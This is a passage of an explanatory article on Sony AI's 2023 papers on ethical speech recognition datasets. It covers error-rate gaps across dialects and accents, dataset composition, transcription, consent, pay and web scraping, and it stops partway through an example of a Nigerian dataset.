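# Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and Sony AI on Ethical Speech Recognition Datasets

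## The two papers and the problem they address

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into written text. People use it to caption online videos, dictate text and talk to their phones. Developers build it using speech datasets, which are collections of recordings, usually with transcripts and metadata such as the speaker's age or the type of microphone. The people whose voices or personal details are in a dataset are called its data subjects.

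In 2023 researchers at Sony AI, a subsidiary that Sony Group set up in 2020, published two papers on how to assemble such datasets ethically. *Considerations for Ethical Speech Recognition Datasets* (Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2023) sets out five practices for collecting and using recordings. It is a short paper that accompanied a talk in February at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) lists 28 questions for the makers of a speech dataset to answer in writing. It appeared in June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

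### How a recogniser learns, and what counts as an error

A recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts. In the encoder-decoder design, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe it, the software cuts the audio into short overlapping windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and turns each window into a list of numbers describing the sound. One half of the network, the encoder, converts that sequence into a more abstract representation. The other half, the decoder, writes the text one letter (or word fragment) at a time, and at each step gives every possible next letter a probability. Training compares those probabilities with the reference transcript, the text that developers treat as the correct record of what the speaker said. The quantity to bring down is

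L = −Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

where X is the audio and yᵢ is the i-th letter of the reference transcript. If the decoder gives the right letter a probability of 0.9, that letter adds about 0.1 to the total; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The training procedure then nudges the network's internal weights so that the total falls, and repeats this over hundreds or thousands of hours of speech.

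That formula measures correctness only against the transcript, so if the annotator (the person who transcribes or labels the recording) misheard a word, training pushes the network towards the mishearing.

Transcripts are expensive, and some systems need fewer of them. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two of the systems that Jurafsky and Martin cover, first train on audio alone by predicting the sounds in hidden stretches of a recording. Developers then finish the training on a smaller transcribed set. However, the training data still lacks any way of speaking that nobody recorded.

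The standard score for a finished system is the word error rate. An alignment program finds the smallest number of substituted, deleted and inserted words that separates the system's output from the reference transcript, and divides by the length of the reference:

Word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

Suppose the reference has ten words, "please send the signed form to my office before noon", and the system writes "please send a signed form to office before noon today". It has substituted "a" for "the", deleted "my" and inserted "today". Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. A system that turns a two-word answer into five wrong words has a rate of 250%.

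The measure weighs every word equally, so dropping "my" counts against the system as much as dropping "noon". Jurafsky and Martin report that researchers mostly agree this is a defect but have not found a replacement that suits every application.

### Kinds of speech

Both Sony AI papers concern differences in how people speak, and the FAccT paper defines the terms. An accent is a distinctive pronunciation, rhythm and intonation, as in French-accented Spanish. A dialect can also differ in grammar, meaning and usage, and typically arises when one group of speakers lives apart from the rest. African American Vernacular English is an example. The distinction is not sharp, and Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues count Texan English as both. Variety is a neutral term for accents, dialects and other ways of speaking, such as the speech adults use with small children.

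Code-switching means alternating between two or more varieties, as in the sentence "quiero ir al mall next Tuesday". Speakers often do it without noticing. The authors use the term "linguistic subpopulation" for all groups whose speech differs in such ways, and for people with impaired or atypical speech, such as a stutter.

Speech datasets also differ in whether the speaker is reading or talking freely. In read speech, the speaker reads a prompt aloud, like the volunteers who record Wikipedia sentences for the public dataset Common Voice. In spontaneous speech, the speaker talks freely, for instance in an interview, even if somebody else picked the topic. People articulate more carefully when reading aloud, which makes their speech easier to recognise. Jurafsky and Martin collected error rates from about 2023–24: 1.4% on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech, a dataset of English audiobooks, 5.8%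 on telephone conversations between strangers, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Microphones and noise account for some of the last figure, so the gap isn't due only to the difference between reading and talking. Still, a developer who tests a system only on audiobooks will badly overestimate its accuracy on dinner-party conversation.

### Authors, thesis and five practices

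The WSDM paper has two authors, Papakyriakopoulos and Alice Xiang. The FAccT paper has eight, six of them then at Sony AI and two at Cornell University. Papakyriakopoulos and Anna Seo Gyeong Choi of Cornell contributed equally as joint first authors. Allison Koenecke, also of Cornell, was co-principal investigator with Xiang. The other four are Jerone Andrews, Rebecca Bourke, William Thong and Dora Zhao. Papakyriakopoulos has since left Sony for the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he has been Professor of Societal Computing since 2024. According to an interview in TUM's *NewIn* series, he also heads the Civic Machines Lab at the university's think tank.

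In the WSDM paper, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang argue that speech acquisition "focuses on minimizing collection effort", whether developers train recognisers on existing public datasets or on speech crawled from the web in bulk. Datasets include recordings of the Bible and of parliamentary debates because these already exist, regardless of who the eventual users will be. The resulting systems make more errors for people who speak differently from the majority in the recordings. Crawling brings in a wider range of voices, but Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang object to it on other grounds, including privacy.

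That is a claim about why datasets look the way they do, and the two authors infer it from what the datasets contain. Later evidence fits it reasonably well. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, went through the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices. Where speech was the main material, most of it was read speech, and they suggest that this may be because audiobooks make it easy to get. LibriSpeech alone turned up in half of the speech recognition papers on PapersWithCode, the website they used to track which datasets researchers work with. (Xiang is one of the authors, so this is the same group looking again.)

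For *Right the docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners who work with voice data or something close to it. One open-source developer described people like themselves as "scavengers" who take free datasets because commercial ones cost tens of thousands of dollars. So at least some people use whatever data they can find because they can't afford anything else, which "minimizing effort" doesn't quite capture.

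Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang's alternative consists of five practices:

- Situated data collection: record the range of voices, rooms and devices found among the intended users, and store these properties as metadata.
- Sociotechnical design: settle the technical, ethical and political requirements of the application first, and design the dataset to meet them.
- Reflexive transcribing: choose annotators who share the speakers' demographics, or report where they do not.
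- Consent, privacy and respect: get signed consent to a stated use, guard against re-identification, delete data on request, and pay people.
- Benevolent deployment: write licences that forbid biometric identification and malicious uses such as surveillance.

Developers need the metadata in the first practice to diagnose failures later. When a recogniser fails for older speakers with a certain accent, a developer can trace the failure to the training data only if someone noted the speakers' ages and accents during collection. Most of the practices on this list cost more than downloading audiobooks, and the WSDM paper doesn't estimate how much more.

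### From the general datasheet to the speech datasheet

The FAccT paper takes its form from *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a standard list of questions about a dataset, in seven sections that follow the dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the individuals in it consented and to what exact wording, and whether they can withdraw their consent.

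Gebru and colleagues advised dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change course, and to answer them as the work proceeds. They phrased the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and advised against automating the process, because the questions are meant to make creators think as well as to tell users what they are getting. They also tested drafts with product teams at two large technology companies. An early version had a section on legal and ethical considerations that teams tended to leave blank, so Gebru and colleagues moved its questions into the other sections.

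They did not expect one list to suit every field. Speech is a good example of why. The general datasheet has a question about whether a dataset identifies subpopulations "by age, gender", but none that would bring out whether the speakers were reading or talking, or whether the annotators understood their dialect. The augmented datasheet keeps the general questions and adds 28 of its own:

| Stage | Added questions | One thing creators have to explain |
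|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | How they chose which linguistic subpopulations to focus on |
| Composition | 10 | How many hours, speakers and words the dataset holds for each type of speech |
| Collection | 5 | Whether data subjects agreed to the release of metadata such as disability status |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 6 | How familiar the annotators were with the speakers' dialects and accents |
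| Uses, distribution and maintenance | 4 | Whether they redacted sensitive details in the transcript, the audio or both |

The 28 questions contain little about consent because the general datasheet already covers consent to the recording itself. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues supply a template that merges the two lists.

Each added question comes with a few paragraphs on why the answer matters, and some of the reasons are not obvious. For example, one question is whether the recordings contain background noise. US studies have found that poorer neighbourhoods are louder, so careless handling of noise during cleaning may also remove the conditions in which poorer people speak. As far as Reid and Williams knew in late 2023, no other documentation scheme of this kind existed for spoken-language data.

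The two Sony AI papers set different standards. Under the WSDM practices, data subjects should sign consent forms and creators should pay them, so a dataset without consent forms falls short. A creator can answer the FAccT datasheet's questions simply by disclosing that they scraped the recordings without asking anyone, or that their annotators had never heard the dialect they were transcribing. The difference is not absolute, because the WSDM practice on transcription allows disclosure as a fallback, and the commentary around the FAccT questions repeatedly uses the word "should".

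One argument for stopping at disclosure is that a fixed rule can burden the wrong people. If every dataset had to balance its speakers by age and gender, the authors point out, the heaviest burden would fall on researchers recording minority languages, where each hour of speech is already slow and costly to get. They also mention reading tests, whose makers may want a recogniser that accepts only the standard form of a language. The people building the test have to decide whether that is fair, and a datasheet can only give them information for that decision. The weakness of disclosure is that a creator can answer all the questions honestly and change nothing.

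### The review behind the questions

The authors based the 28 questions on their own experience and a two-part literature review. For the first part, they searched three public repositories, Papers with Code, Hugging Face and OpenSLR, for datasets matching the word "speech", and found 432. After they removed duplicates and mislabelled entries by hand, 220 remained. They looked through all 220 for good practices and problems, then chose 100 at random to code in detail. The coding sheet had 26 features, including hours of speech, pay, how the creators classified accents, and whether they reported informed consent.

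For the second part, the authors searched five databases and several conferences for "speech" together with words such as "bias", "accent" or "dialect", and found 1,415 research papers. They narrowed these to 335 by reading the abstracts, set aside those mainly about making models more robust by technical means, and read the remaining 178 closely. They then collected the ethical issues from both parts, sorted them by stage of the dataset's life, and wrote questions to match.

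This is a sensible way to find out what to ask. A problem found in only a few datasets can deserve a question, so the sample hardly needs to be perfectly representative. The review can also support rough estimates of how often public datasets document a given property. With 100 datasets drawn at random from 220, a share in the sample should be within about seven percentage points of the share in the whole set, at the usual 95% level. We can learn much less from the review about the private collections companies use to train their commercial products, since those don't appear in public repositories.

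Like any study of this type, the review is also limited by what dataset creators document. Its consent feature records whether creators acknowledge having obtained consent, so a team that collected a signed form from every speaker but never mentioned it is recorded the same way as a team that asked nobody. Hutiri and colleagues allow for this in their later audit, where a "yes" or "no" on each of the 143 indicators shows only whether the documentation contains the information and is not a judgment of the dataset itself. Checking whether speakers gave consent would require looking at the consent forms.

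To find out who looks for the missing entries, one has to ask people, as Reid and Williams did. They also did their own, much smaller review of the documents for nine datasets. One practitioner they interviewed needed to know the speakers' gender to balance the training data and to test the system on men and women separately. The practitioner sometimes had to dig deep into a corpus to find this information, and sometimes it wasn't there.

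## Whose speech is recorded and how it is transcribed

### Unequal error rates

The best-known evidence that speech recognisers work worse for some people than for others comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues. (Koenecke later co-led the FAccT paper.) The researchers ran recordings of 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The recordings of Black speakers were interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), made in Washington DC, Rochester in New York State and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The recordings of white speakers were interviews from two parts of California. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched them by the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length, and scored the systems against transcripts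 by human experts.

The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. The average was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The error rate passed 50%, the point at which a transcript could be considered useless, for 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

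A recogniser can fail on a dialect because it learned too little about how the speakers sound, or because their words and grammar differ from those it predicts. Vocabulary wasn't the problem here. Google's system, for example, had at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of the white speakers' words in its vocabulary.

Grammar was harder to check because the companies' language models (the components that predict the next word from the previous ones) were not public. Koenecke and colleagues instead used three public models, including GPT-2, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable continuations a phrase has under the model, so lower is better. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 305 on "he a pastor", an ordinary sentence in African American Vernacular English, and 67 on "he's a pastor". But its perplexity across all the clips was lower for the Black speakers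 (45 against 55), at least partly because they used fewer different words. When the researchers compared identical phrases from both groups, the gap in errors was just as large. Pronunciation is therefore the most likely cause. If so, developers need recordings of these speakers, because more text in their dialect won't be enough.

The two collections differ in where and how the interviews took place, as well as in who was speaking, so the interview conditions could explain some of the gap in error rates. In a sample of clips, Koenecke and colleagues counted features of African American Vernacular English and found 0.047 per word in Rochester and 0.19 in Princeville. The median error rate was 20% in Rochester, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, and 38% in Princeville. This is what we would expect if dialect caused most of the gap, though 13 speakers from Rochester are too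 few to settle the matter.

All of this describes systems from around 2019. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports tests of four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rate across the systems was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers and 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American nation. The gaps varied between systems, although the paper calls them consistent. Amazon's error rates for African American and white speakers were 9% and 7%, Apple's were 24% and 14%, and IBM's were 21% for both groups and 35% for ChicanX speakers. Because the speakers and recordings differ from those of 2020, the smaller average gap doesn't show how much the technology improved.

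Accents still affect accuracy in more recent tests. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) used ten newly recorded hours of English in each of six accents, including Scottish, Filipino and Singaporean, so that no system could have trained on them, and found substantial gaps between standard and accented English. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured a 38% error rate for Whisper Large, an older open model with a reported error rate of 3% on LibriSpeech. They warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the recordings differ in more than accent.

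*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) reports that in clean audio, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (since superseded) had error rates of 6.7% for US accents, 7.2% for Indian and 8.8% for UK ones. With a babble of voices in the background, the rates rose to 27%, 43% and 34%. The margins of error are wide, around 8 points for the US figure and 12 for the Indian one. Still, a developer who tested only on clean audio would have seen almost no difference between US and Indian speakers.

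### Choosing, defining and counting speakers

The 2023 review's findings may help explain such gaps. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues found that about 3% of the speech datasets in their sample included non-binary speakers, and that fewer than 10% were balanced by gender and age. Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang add that most datasets contain only the dominant varieties of a language. They also say that very few include people with disfluent speech, such as a stutter, or with dysarthria, in which poor muscle control makes speech slurred or weak. They give no percentages for these.

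The 3% figure depends on the gender labels available as well as on who was recorded. If a sign-up form offers only "male" and "female", the dataset will appear to have no non-binary speakers even if some were recorded.

Situated data collection and sociotechnical design, the first two practices in the WSDM paper, are meant to prevent such gaps. Suppose a health service wants a phone line on which patients order repeat prescriptions by voice. Sociotechnical design means first working out who will call and what they need. Many callers will be old, some will have slurred speech after a stroke, and they will say drug names, which are more important to recognize correctly than a greeting. The designers also need to know which of these traits tend to occur together. If older people in the region speak a broader dialect than younger ones, filling the quota for "regional accent" with 25-year-olds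 will miss the people who need the service most. Situated collection means recording such callers on ordinary phones in ordinary rooms, and storing their age, accent and device with the audio.

The WSDM paper says the recordings should "correspond to" the future users, which leaves open whether each group should appear in proportion to its numbers or in the quantity the system needs to work for it. If 2% of callers have slurred speech, a proportionate dataset of 1,000 hours has 20 hours of it, which may be far too little. In existing services, people whom the system misunderstands may stop calling and so drop out of the population the designers are trying to match.

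The FAccT datasheet includes questions about how creators chose the groups, whether they used standard definitions, and how the speech is distributed among the groups. The counts should cover combinations of characteristics where possible. Koenecke and colleagues, for example, found a 41% error rate for Black men, which neither the average for Black speakers nor the average for men would reveal.

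Even a carefully documented collection can label its speakers inconsistently. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), which uses CORAAL to separate the effects of pronunciation and grammar, notes that the collection's eight components define age groups separately and that only three record social class. Researchers therefore can't use the labels to compare older working-class speakers across all eight components.

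### VAANI and what a distribution reveals

VAANI is a good test of these questions because its makers set out to represent people as well as languages. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes 31,255 hours of spontaneous speech from 158,441 people in 165 of India's roughly 800 districts. Local coordinators travelled around each district, recruited speakers and showed them pictures to talk about. The speakers were 52.8% female, 47.2% male and 0.04% other, so the dataset looks balanced from these figures alone.

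The plan also called for an even spread of ages between 20 and 70. The speakers' actual ages were very different:

| Age | Planned share | Actual share | Approximate number of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 | 20% | 61.2% | 97,000 |
| 30–40 | 20% | 17.1% | 27,200 |
| 40–50 | 20% | 11.1% | 17,600 |
| 50–60 | 20% | 6.7% | 10,600 |
| 60–70 | 20% | 3.7% | 5,900 |
| Over 70 | none | 0.15% | 240 |

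People over 70 are therefore nearly absent by design, while there are too few people in their sixties because recruitment fell short of the plan. Developers need to know about both gaps, but better recruitment under the same plan would have fixed only the second.

The 5,900 speakers in their sixties would still make a large test set by the standards of the field. However, the fields that Pulikodan and colleagues list as released with each recording include gender, location and languages but not age, which the team also collected. Whether to release such details depends partly on what the speakers agreed to. Developers can see from the published age distribution that a system trained on VAANI may do badly with older people, but they would have to look elsewhere for a way to test this.

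The audio is unevenly distributed across the 105 languages. Hindi accounts for 48% of it, while twenty-six languages have less than an hour each, and Kuki has about two minutes. The Hindi also varies somewhat by region. Pulikodan and colleagues trained separate models on Hindi from nine states, and the models tended to do better on speech from nearby states than from distant ones.

Requiring datasets to report speakers' ages seems much better than requiring them to balance those ages, at least until someone sells older people a product built on the data. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn about the burden on minority-language researchers, and their warning applies to VAANI. A strict rule on age balance would count against its 486 hours of Chakma and 121 hours of Wancho, languages for which hardly any other open recordings exist.

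### Rooms and reading matter

VAANI's recording rules excluded television, kitchen sounds, crying children and echoing rooms. Someone sharing one room with a young family would have had to record elsewhere. This is why Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues treat noise as a social marker. They associate it with poverty, and also cite US research that links louder surroundings to "linguistic isolation", meaning households where nobody over 14 speaks English very well. The people with the noisiest recordings may therefore also have the accents a recogniser handles least well, and the Gemini results suggest that each problem can make the other worse.

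Developers can't learn from a quiet recording what the speaker's home sounds like, although they can add artificial noise later. Quiet recordings are still useful for purposes such as preserving a language or building a synthetic voice.

The datasheet also includes a question about whether the content of the speech results in "symbolic violence", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for non-physical harm that appears in the difference in power between social groups. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues apply the term to datasets that impose religious, political or cultural values. Their main examples are readings from the Bible and from novels with colonialist themes. Having to read such a text aloud could add to a sense of powerlessness in a community with a history of missionaries or colonial rule. The researchers advise dataset creators to use topics and words from the speakers' everyday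 lives.

This question is weak on a form because few creators will write that their dataset commits symbolic violence. It would be more useful to ask who chose the texts and whether the speakers could refuse them, since the same Bible passage may be unwelcome in one community and a favourite in another. VAANI avoids much of this problem by using pictures, many of them from the speaker's own district. Speakers choose their own words, and people who can't read can take part.

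### Gaps as a record of power

Markl (2022), in *Mind the data gap(s)*, argues that these gaps reflect who holds power, as well as what look like failures of planning or recruitment. For any dataset, Markl asks who is missing, who might be harmed as a result, why the gap exists, who did the work and who paid for it.

One of the two worked examples is Switchboard-2, a collection of American telephone conversations from the late 1990s. The US Department of Defense funded it for research on recognising speakers by voice, and developers later used parts of it as a standard test for speech recognition. The organisers recruited mainly through universities and researchers' personal networks, so most speakers were students and the average age was about 24. They noted where speakers grew up but not their race. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well a system performs for Black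 or older speakers.

Convenience could also explain these facts, and Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang use it to explain the state of speech datasets. Markl's two examples illustrate the argument about power but don't prove it. The two explanations are compatible, because who is convenient to record depends on who runs the project, but they lead to different advice. If convenience is the problem, the remedy is to spend more and recruit better. Markl thinks that including people can also harm them. For example, US prisons use speech recognition to monitor inmates' calls, and a dataset with more of the inmates' dialects could make the monitoring more accurate. The first step should therefore be to ask the community what it wants, and sometimes the right decision is to build nothing.

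In the 2021 release of Common Voice English, 51% of recordings had no accent label and 40% had no listed gender. Without these labels, nobody can compare error rates between groups. But requiring volunteers to answer would mean collecting more of their private information, and might lead some to leave or give false answers. Markl suggests encouraging people to answer and telling them how developers will use the information.

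### Who writes the transcript

Recording the right people doesn't help much if annotators change their words. For example, a speaker of African American English might say "he be working late". The habitual "be" means that he regularly works late, whether or not he is at work now. An annotator who doesn't know the form might write "he is working late". A recogniser that outputs the speaker's exact words would then have a word error rate of 25%, because one of its four words differs from the transcript, while a recogniser that makes the annotator's mistake would have a rate of 0%.

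*Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) reports that researchers have linked this feature to higher error rates. However, inaccurate reference transcripts can make the measured gap between dialects too large or too small, depending on whether the system makes the same "corrections" as the annotator.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite Wirth and Peinl's *ASR in German* (2022) for the finding that flawed transcripts account for over 15% of recognition errors, and add that such flaws often come from annotators who aren't fluent in a dialect. Wirth and Peinl ran six systems on a range of German datasets and classified by hand 2,000 samples that all six had got wrong. Flawed transcripts accounted for 17.85% of these errors. When the output of all six systems differs from a transcript, there is a good chance that the transcript is wrong, so the share among all errors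 is probably lower.

Wirth and Peinl attribute the errors in the reference transcripts to badly converted numbers, paraphrases, and software that matched audio to existing text inaccurately, not to the annotators' knowledge of dialect. In one case the speaker said "warten" (wait), all six systems wrote "warten", and the reference had "warteten" (waited). They discuss dialect under a separate category, the 11% of errors where even human listeners couldn't produce a clear transcript. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite other research for the point about dialect, so it may well be right, but the German percentage doesn't measure it.

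The study has stronger evidence that systems learn the mistakes in their transcripts. Some transcripts of European Parliament speeches began with "Herr Präsident" (Mr President) when the speaker hadn't said it. Models trained on them added the phrase to the start of their transcripts of other recordings, including TED talks.

The WSDM paper's remedy is reflexive transcribing, in which annotators ideally share the speakers' demographics. The datasheet's questions are instead about annotators' training and their familiarity with the vocabulary, dialects and accents. Those are better criteria, because demographics are only a rough guide to what somebody can understand. The Black speakers in Rochester and Princeville spoke quite differently, so a Black annotator from one place might struggle with recordings from the other.

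VAANI's transcribers had to come from the same district as the speaker. This is a practical compromise, though some districts have as many as 15 recorded languages. The guidelines tell transcribers not to paraphrase or correct grammar, and to keep slang, repetitions and stutters. One automatic check works against this by flagging transcripts to which a language model assigns a low probability. As "he a pastor" showed, these can include correct dialect. Human reviewers from the district check the flagged files, so a reviewer who knows the dialect can keep the transcript.

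The datasheet also includes questions about how consistently annotators worked and how the creators validated the transcripts. Agreement between annotators is worth reporting, but two annotators who don't know habitual "be" can both wrongly transcribe it as "is".

Machine-made transcripts are cheaper, but Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues warn that they can carry one system's biases into the next dataset. That warning needs some updating, because *Beyond WER* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcripts of accented conversation were closer to what speakers meant than those of professional annotators, particularly on local foods, bands and cultural references that the annotators didn't know. The study used the model's output as the reference and had a human verify 750 utterances. This shows that a good model can beat annotators from outside the culture, but not that it would beat the annotators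 from inside it that reflexive transcribing calls for.

A system tested against Gemini's transcripts scores better if it makes the same mistakes as Gemini, so the human check is important. Dahal and Dahal used Gemini 3.1 Pro to transcribe the spontaneous part of their Nepali-accented recordings and describe no such check. Automatic filtering can also distort a dataset. HUI, a German audiobook dataset, excludes sentences that speech recognition software couldn't match to the text, and Wirth and Peinl give this as the reason HUI had the lowest error rates of all the datasets they tested.

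Dataset creators need to state their transcription conventions, such as whether annotators write down "um", swear words and unfinished words. Two of Wirth and Peinl's six systems wrote out fillers such as "äh", which the reference transcripts omitted, and Wirth and Peinl suspect that this raised the systems' error rates. They would like datasets to offer several versions of each transcript, so that users can choose one that suits their application. The system in *Beyond WER* produces two versions, one with the hesitations and false starts and one with corrected words. Both should keep dialect grammar, such as the "be" in "he be working late".

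## Consent, privacy, pay and permitted use

Recording a wider range of speakers means asking more people for their voices, and sometimes for details of their health or background. The last two practices in the WSDM paper cover what dataset creators owe these people and what users may do with the data. Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang list five requirements under these practices, and the datasheet has at least one question relevant to each.

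| WSDM requirement | Question in the original datasheet | Question added for speech |
|---|---|---|
| Signed consent forms that state the exact scope and context of the planned speech recognition applications | Did people consent to the collection and use of their data, and to what exact wording? | Did they also consent to the release of their metadata? Can users see the signed agreements? |
| For public datasets, licence terms that protect speakers from re-identification | What licence or terms of use apply? Could someone identify individuals, directly or by combining the data with other data? | Did the creators redact the transcript, the audio or both? |
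| Removal of a speaker's information on request | Can people revoke their consent later, or for certain uses? | None |
| Pay in line with the country's labour policies | Who was involved in the collection, and what did they earn? | None |
| A ban on biometric identification and on malicious uses such as surveillance | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | None |

Most of the questions on consent and pay come from the general datasheet. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues explain the speech-specific question about metadata with examples from clinical datasets, which may list a speaker's score on a test of cognitive impairment, the cause of a speech disorder, when it began and what surgery the person had. Someone may be happy to publish a recording of their voice but not their diagnosis. The researchers also advise letting speakers describe their own demographics, because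 being mislabelled can hurt people and wrong labels make fairness tests less reliable.

The question on pay fits the requirement badly. Its examples are students, crowdworkers and contractors, so a creator could describe what the annotators earned and leave out the speakers. Even "we paid each speaker $10" wouldn't show whether the creator followed labour policy, because that depends on the country and on how long the work took. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues checked in their review whether datasets reported paying data subjects, so it's a little surprising that they didn't add a question about that pay.

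The consent requirement is much stricter than common practice. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) audited 175 audio datasets that appeared in research papers between May 2023 and May 2024. Of the 59 papers about speech, 35 used LibriVox, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers, or a dataset derived from it. Those volunteers chose to publish their readings, but agreeing to publish an audiobook isn't the same as signing a form that names speech recognition. Under the strict rule, a creator who thinks of a second application has to go back to every speaker. Broader consent avoids this, but speakers then agree to uses that nobody can yet describe to them.

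The ban on harmful uses also needs more detail than the WSDM paper gives. A prison that monitors calls would probably call this security, not malicious surveillance. Biometric identification includes logging in to a bank account by voice, which many people would consider harmless. A licence would have to name the prohibited uses for anyone to know whether they had broken it.

### The argument over scraping

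Developers who scrape recordings from the web avoid most of these obligations. The case for doing so is that the web offers far more speech, and probably a wider range of accents, dialects, languages and speaking styles, than a recording project can reach. Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang acknowledge the argument about variety, and cite OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper as an example of the approach. They have three objections:

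- The transcripts are of unknown quality. Creators have to rely on whatever captions they find, on machine transcripts that may be biased, or on annotators who may not know the speakers' dialects.
- The composition of the dataset is unknown, so developers lack the metadata they need to trace failures.
- The speakers don't know that they are in the dataset. Even legal scraping can violate their privacy and expose them to risks that nobody has told them about.

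The *TEDI* audit by Hutiri and colleagues covered 114 datasets, many of them video collections. Creators had scraped the recordings in 30% of the datasets, taken them from an existing collection in 25% and recruited people directly in 23%. Agnew and colleagues found scraping in a similar share, 24%, of 80 speech datasets.

Scraping helps with scale. In TEDI, most datasets of up to 10 hours came from people recruited directly. Creators used a wide variety of methods for datasets of 10 to 1,000 hours, and scraping dominated above 1,000 hours.

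However, a larger dataset isn't necessarily more varied. Agnew and colleagues counted about 574,000 hours of speech in the datasets they audited. European Parliament recordings made up 400,000 of those hours and Spotify podcasts another 100,000. The privacy objection also depends on the source. A politician speaking in Parliament knows that people will record and replay the speech, but someone who uploads a family video may expect only a few relatives to watch.

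The main exception to the pattern is Common Voice. TEDI gives its size as 32,121 hours, all from volunteers. VAANI, the Indian dataset, has since reached almost the same size. So creators can collect tens of thousands of hours without scraping, although spread over many languages. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues cite a suggestion from Mozilla, which runs Common Voice, that a production system ideally needs 10,000 checked hours per language. They also cite findings that under 20 hours of speech in a new language can greatly reduce the errors of a model already trained on other speech. This makes small, consented datasets more useful, but the earlier training still needs a lot of audio.

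Common Voice would fail a literal reading of the WSDM requirement on pay because its speakers are unpaid. Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang don't discuss volunteers. An exception for people who donate their voices to a public resource seems sensible, because it would be odd to count the largest volunteer project as unethical for not paying its speakers.

TEDI supports the objections about composition and consent better than the one about transcripts. More than half of the directly collected datasets, and just under half of the crowdsourced ones, had some information about whom they represent. Just over half of the crowdsourced datasets had information about whether people were paid. Scraped datasets had almost no information on any ethical category apart from licensing and ownership, and information about consent and privacy was "conspicuously absent". Poor transcripts also occur outside scraped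 datasets. About 28% of all the datasets had annotations produced automatically, mostly text from speech recognition software.

These results describe the datasets' documentation, which Hutiri and colleagues coded generously. A dataset counted as covering consent if its documentation answered any one of nine questions, including whether consent was voluntary, whether it was informed and whether people could revoke it after collection. A dataset with one sentence about voluntary participation was therefore coded the same as one with a published consent form and a working withdrawal process.

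A missing entry on consent doesn't prove that a dataset's creators never asked for it. There is less doubt when they scraped the data, because creators who never contact the speakers can't ask them. The audit can't show that recruiting speakers makes creators more careful about consent, because creators who already care about it may be more likely to recruit.

### Consent from a community

Individual consent forms wouldn't fully resolve another objection to Whisper. Agnew and colleagues, citing a 2023 piece by Mahelona and colleagues, report that Māori have accused OpenAI of training Whisper on recordings of their language, te reo Māori, without permission, and that Whisper then transcribes it incorrectly, which could damage the language's integrity.

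This claim concerns a community's rights over its language as well as the rights of the people in the recordings. Even if every speaker had signed a consent form, other Māori could object that a few hundred individuals had no authority to hand over something that belongs to everyone who speaks the language. It isn't obvious who does have that authority, or what should happen when members of the community disagree.

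The WSDM requirement applies to individual data subjects and does not solve this problem. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues go a little further in the FAccT paper, advising creators who work with vulnerable communities or languages with little data to consult and cooperate with local people, but in their 28 questions they never directly ask whether creators did so. TEDI comes closer, with an indicator on whether the consent process fits the cultural context.

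The two parts of the accusation also need different remedies. OpenAI could reduce transcription errors by training on more te reo Māori, but doing so without permission would make the first complaint worse. A community that controls the recordings can decide whether better transcription is worth sharing them.

### Pay and consent in a Nigerian dataset

*NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that meets several of the WSDM requirements. The researchers recorded 284 people reading sentences in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá, Nigerian Pidgin and English, to train and test speech translation. All participants gave informed consent for their recordings to be used in speech translation research. The researchers plan to prohibit attempts to re-identify speakers, and don't intend to release names, phone numbers or other identifying details.

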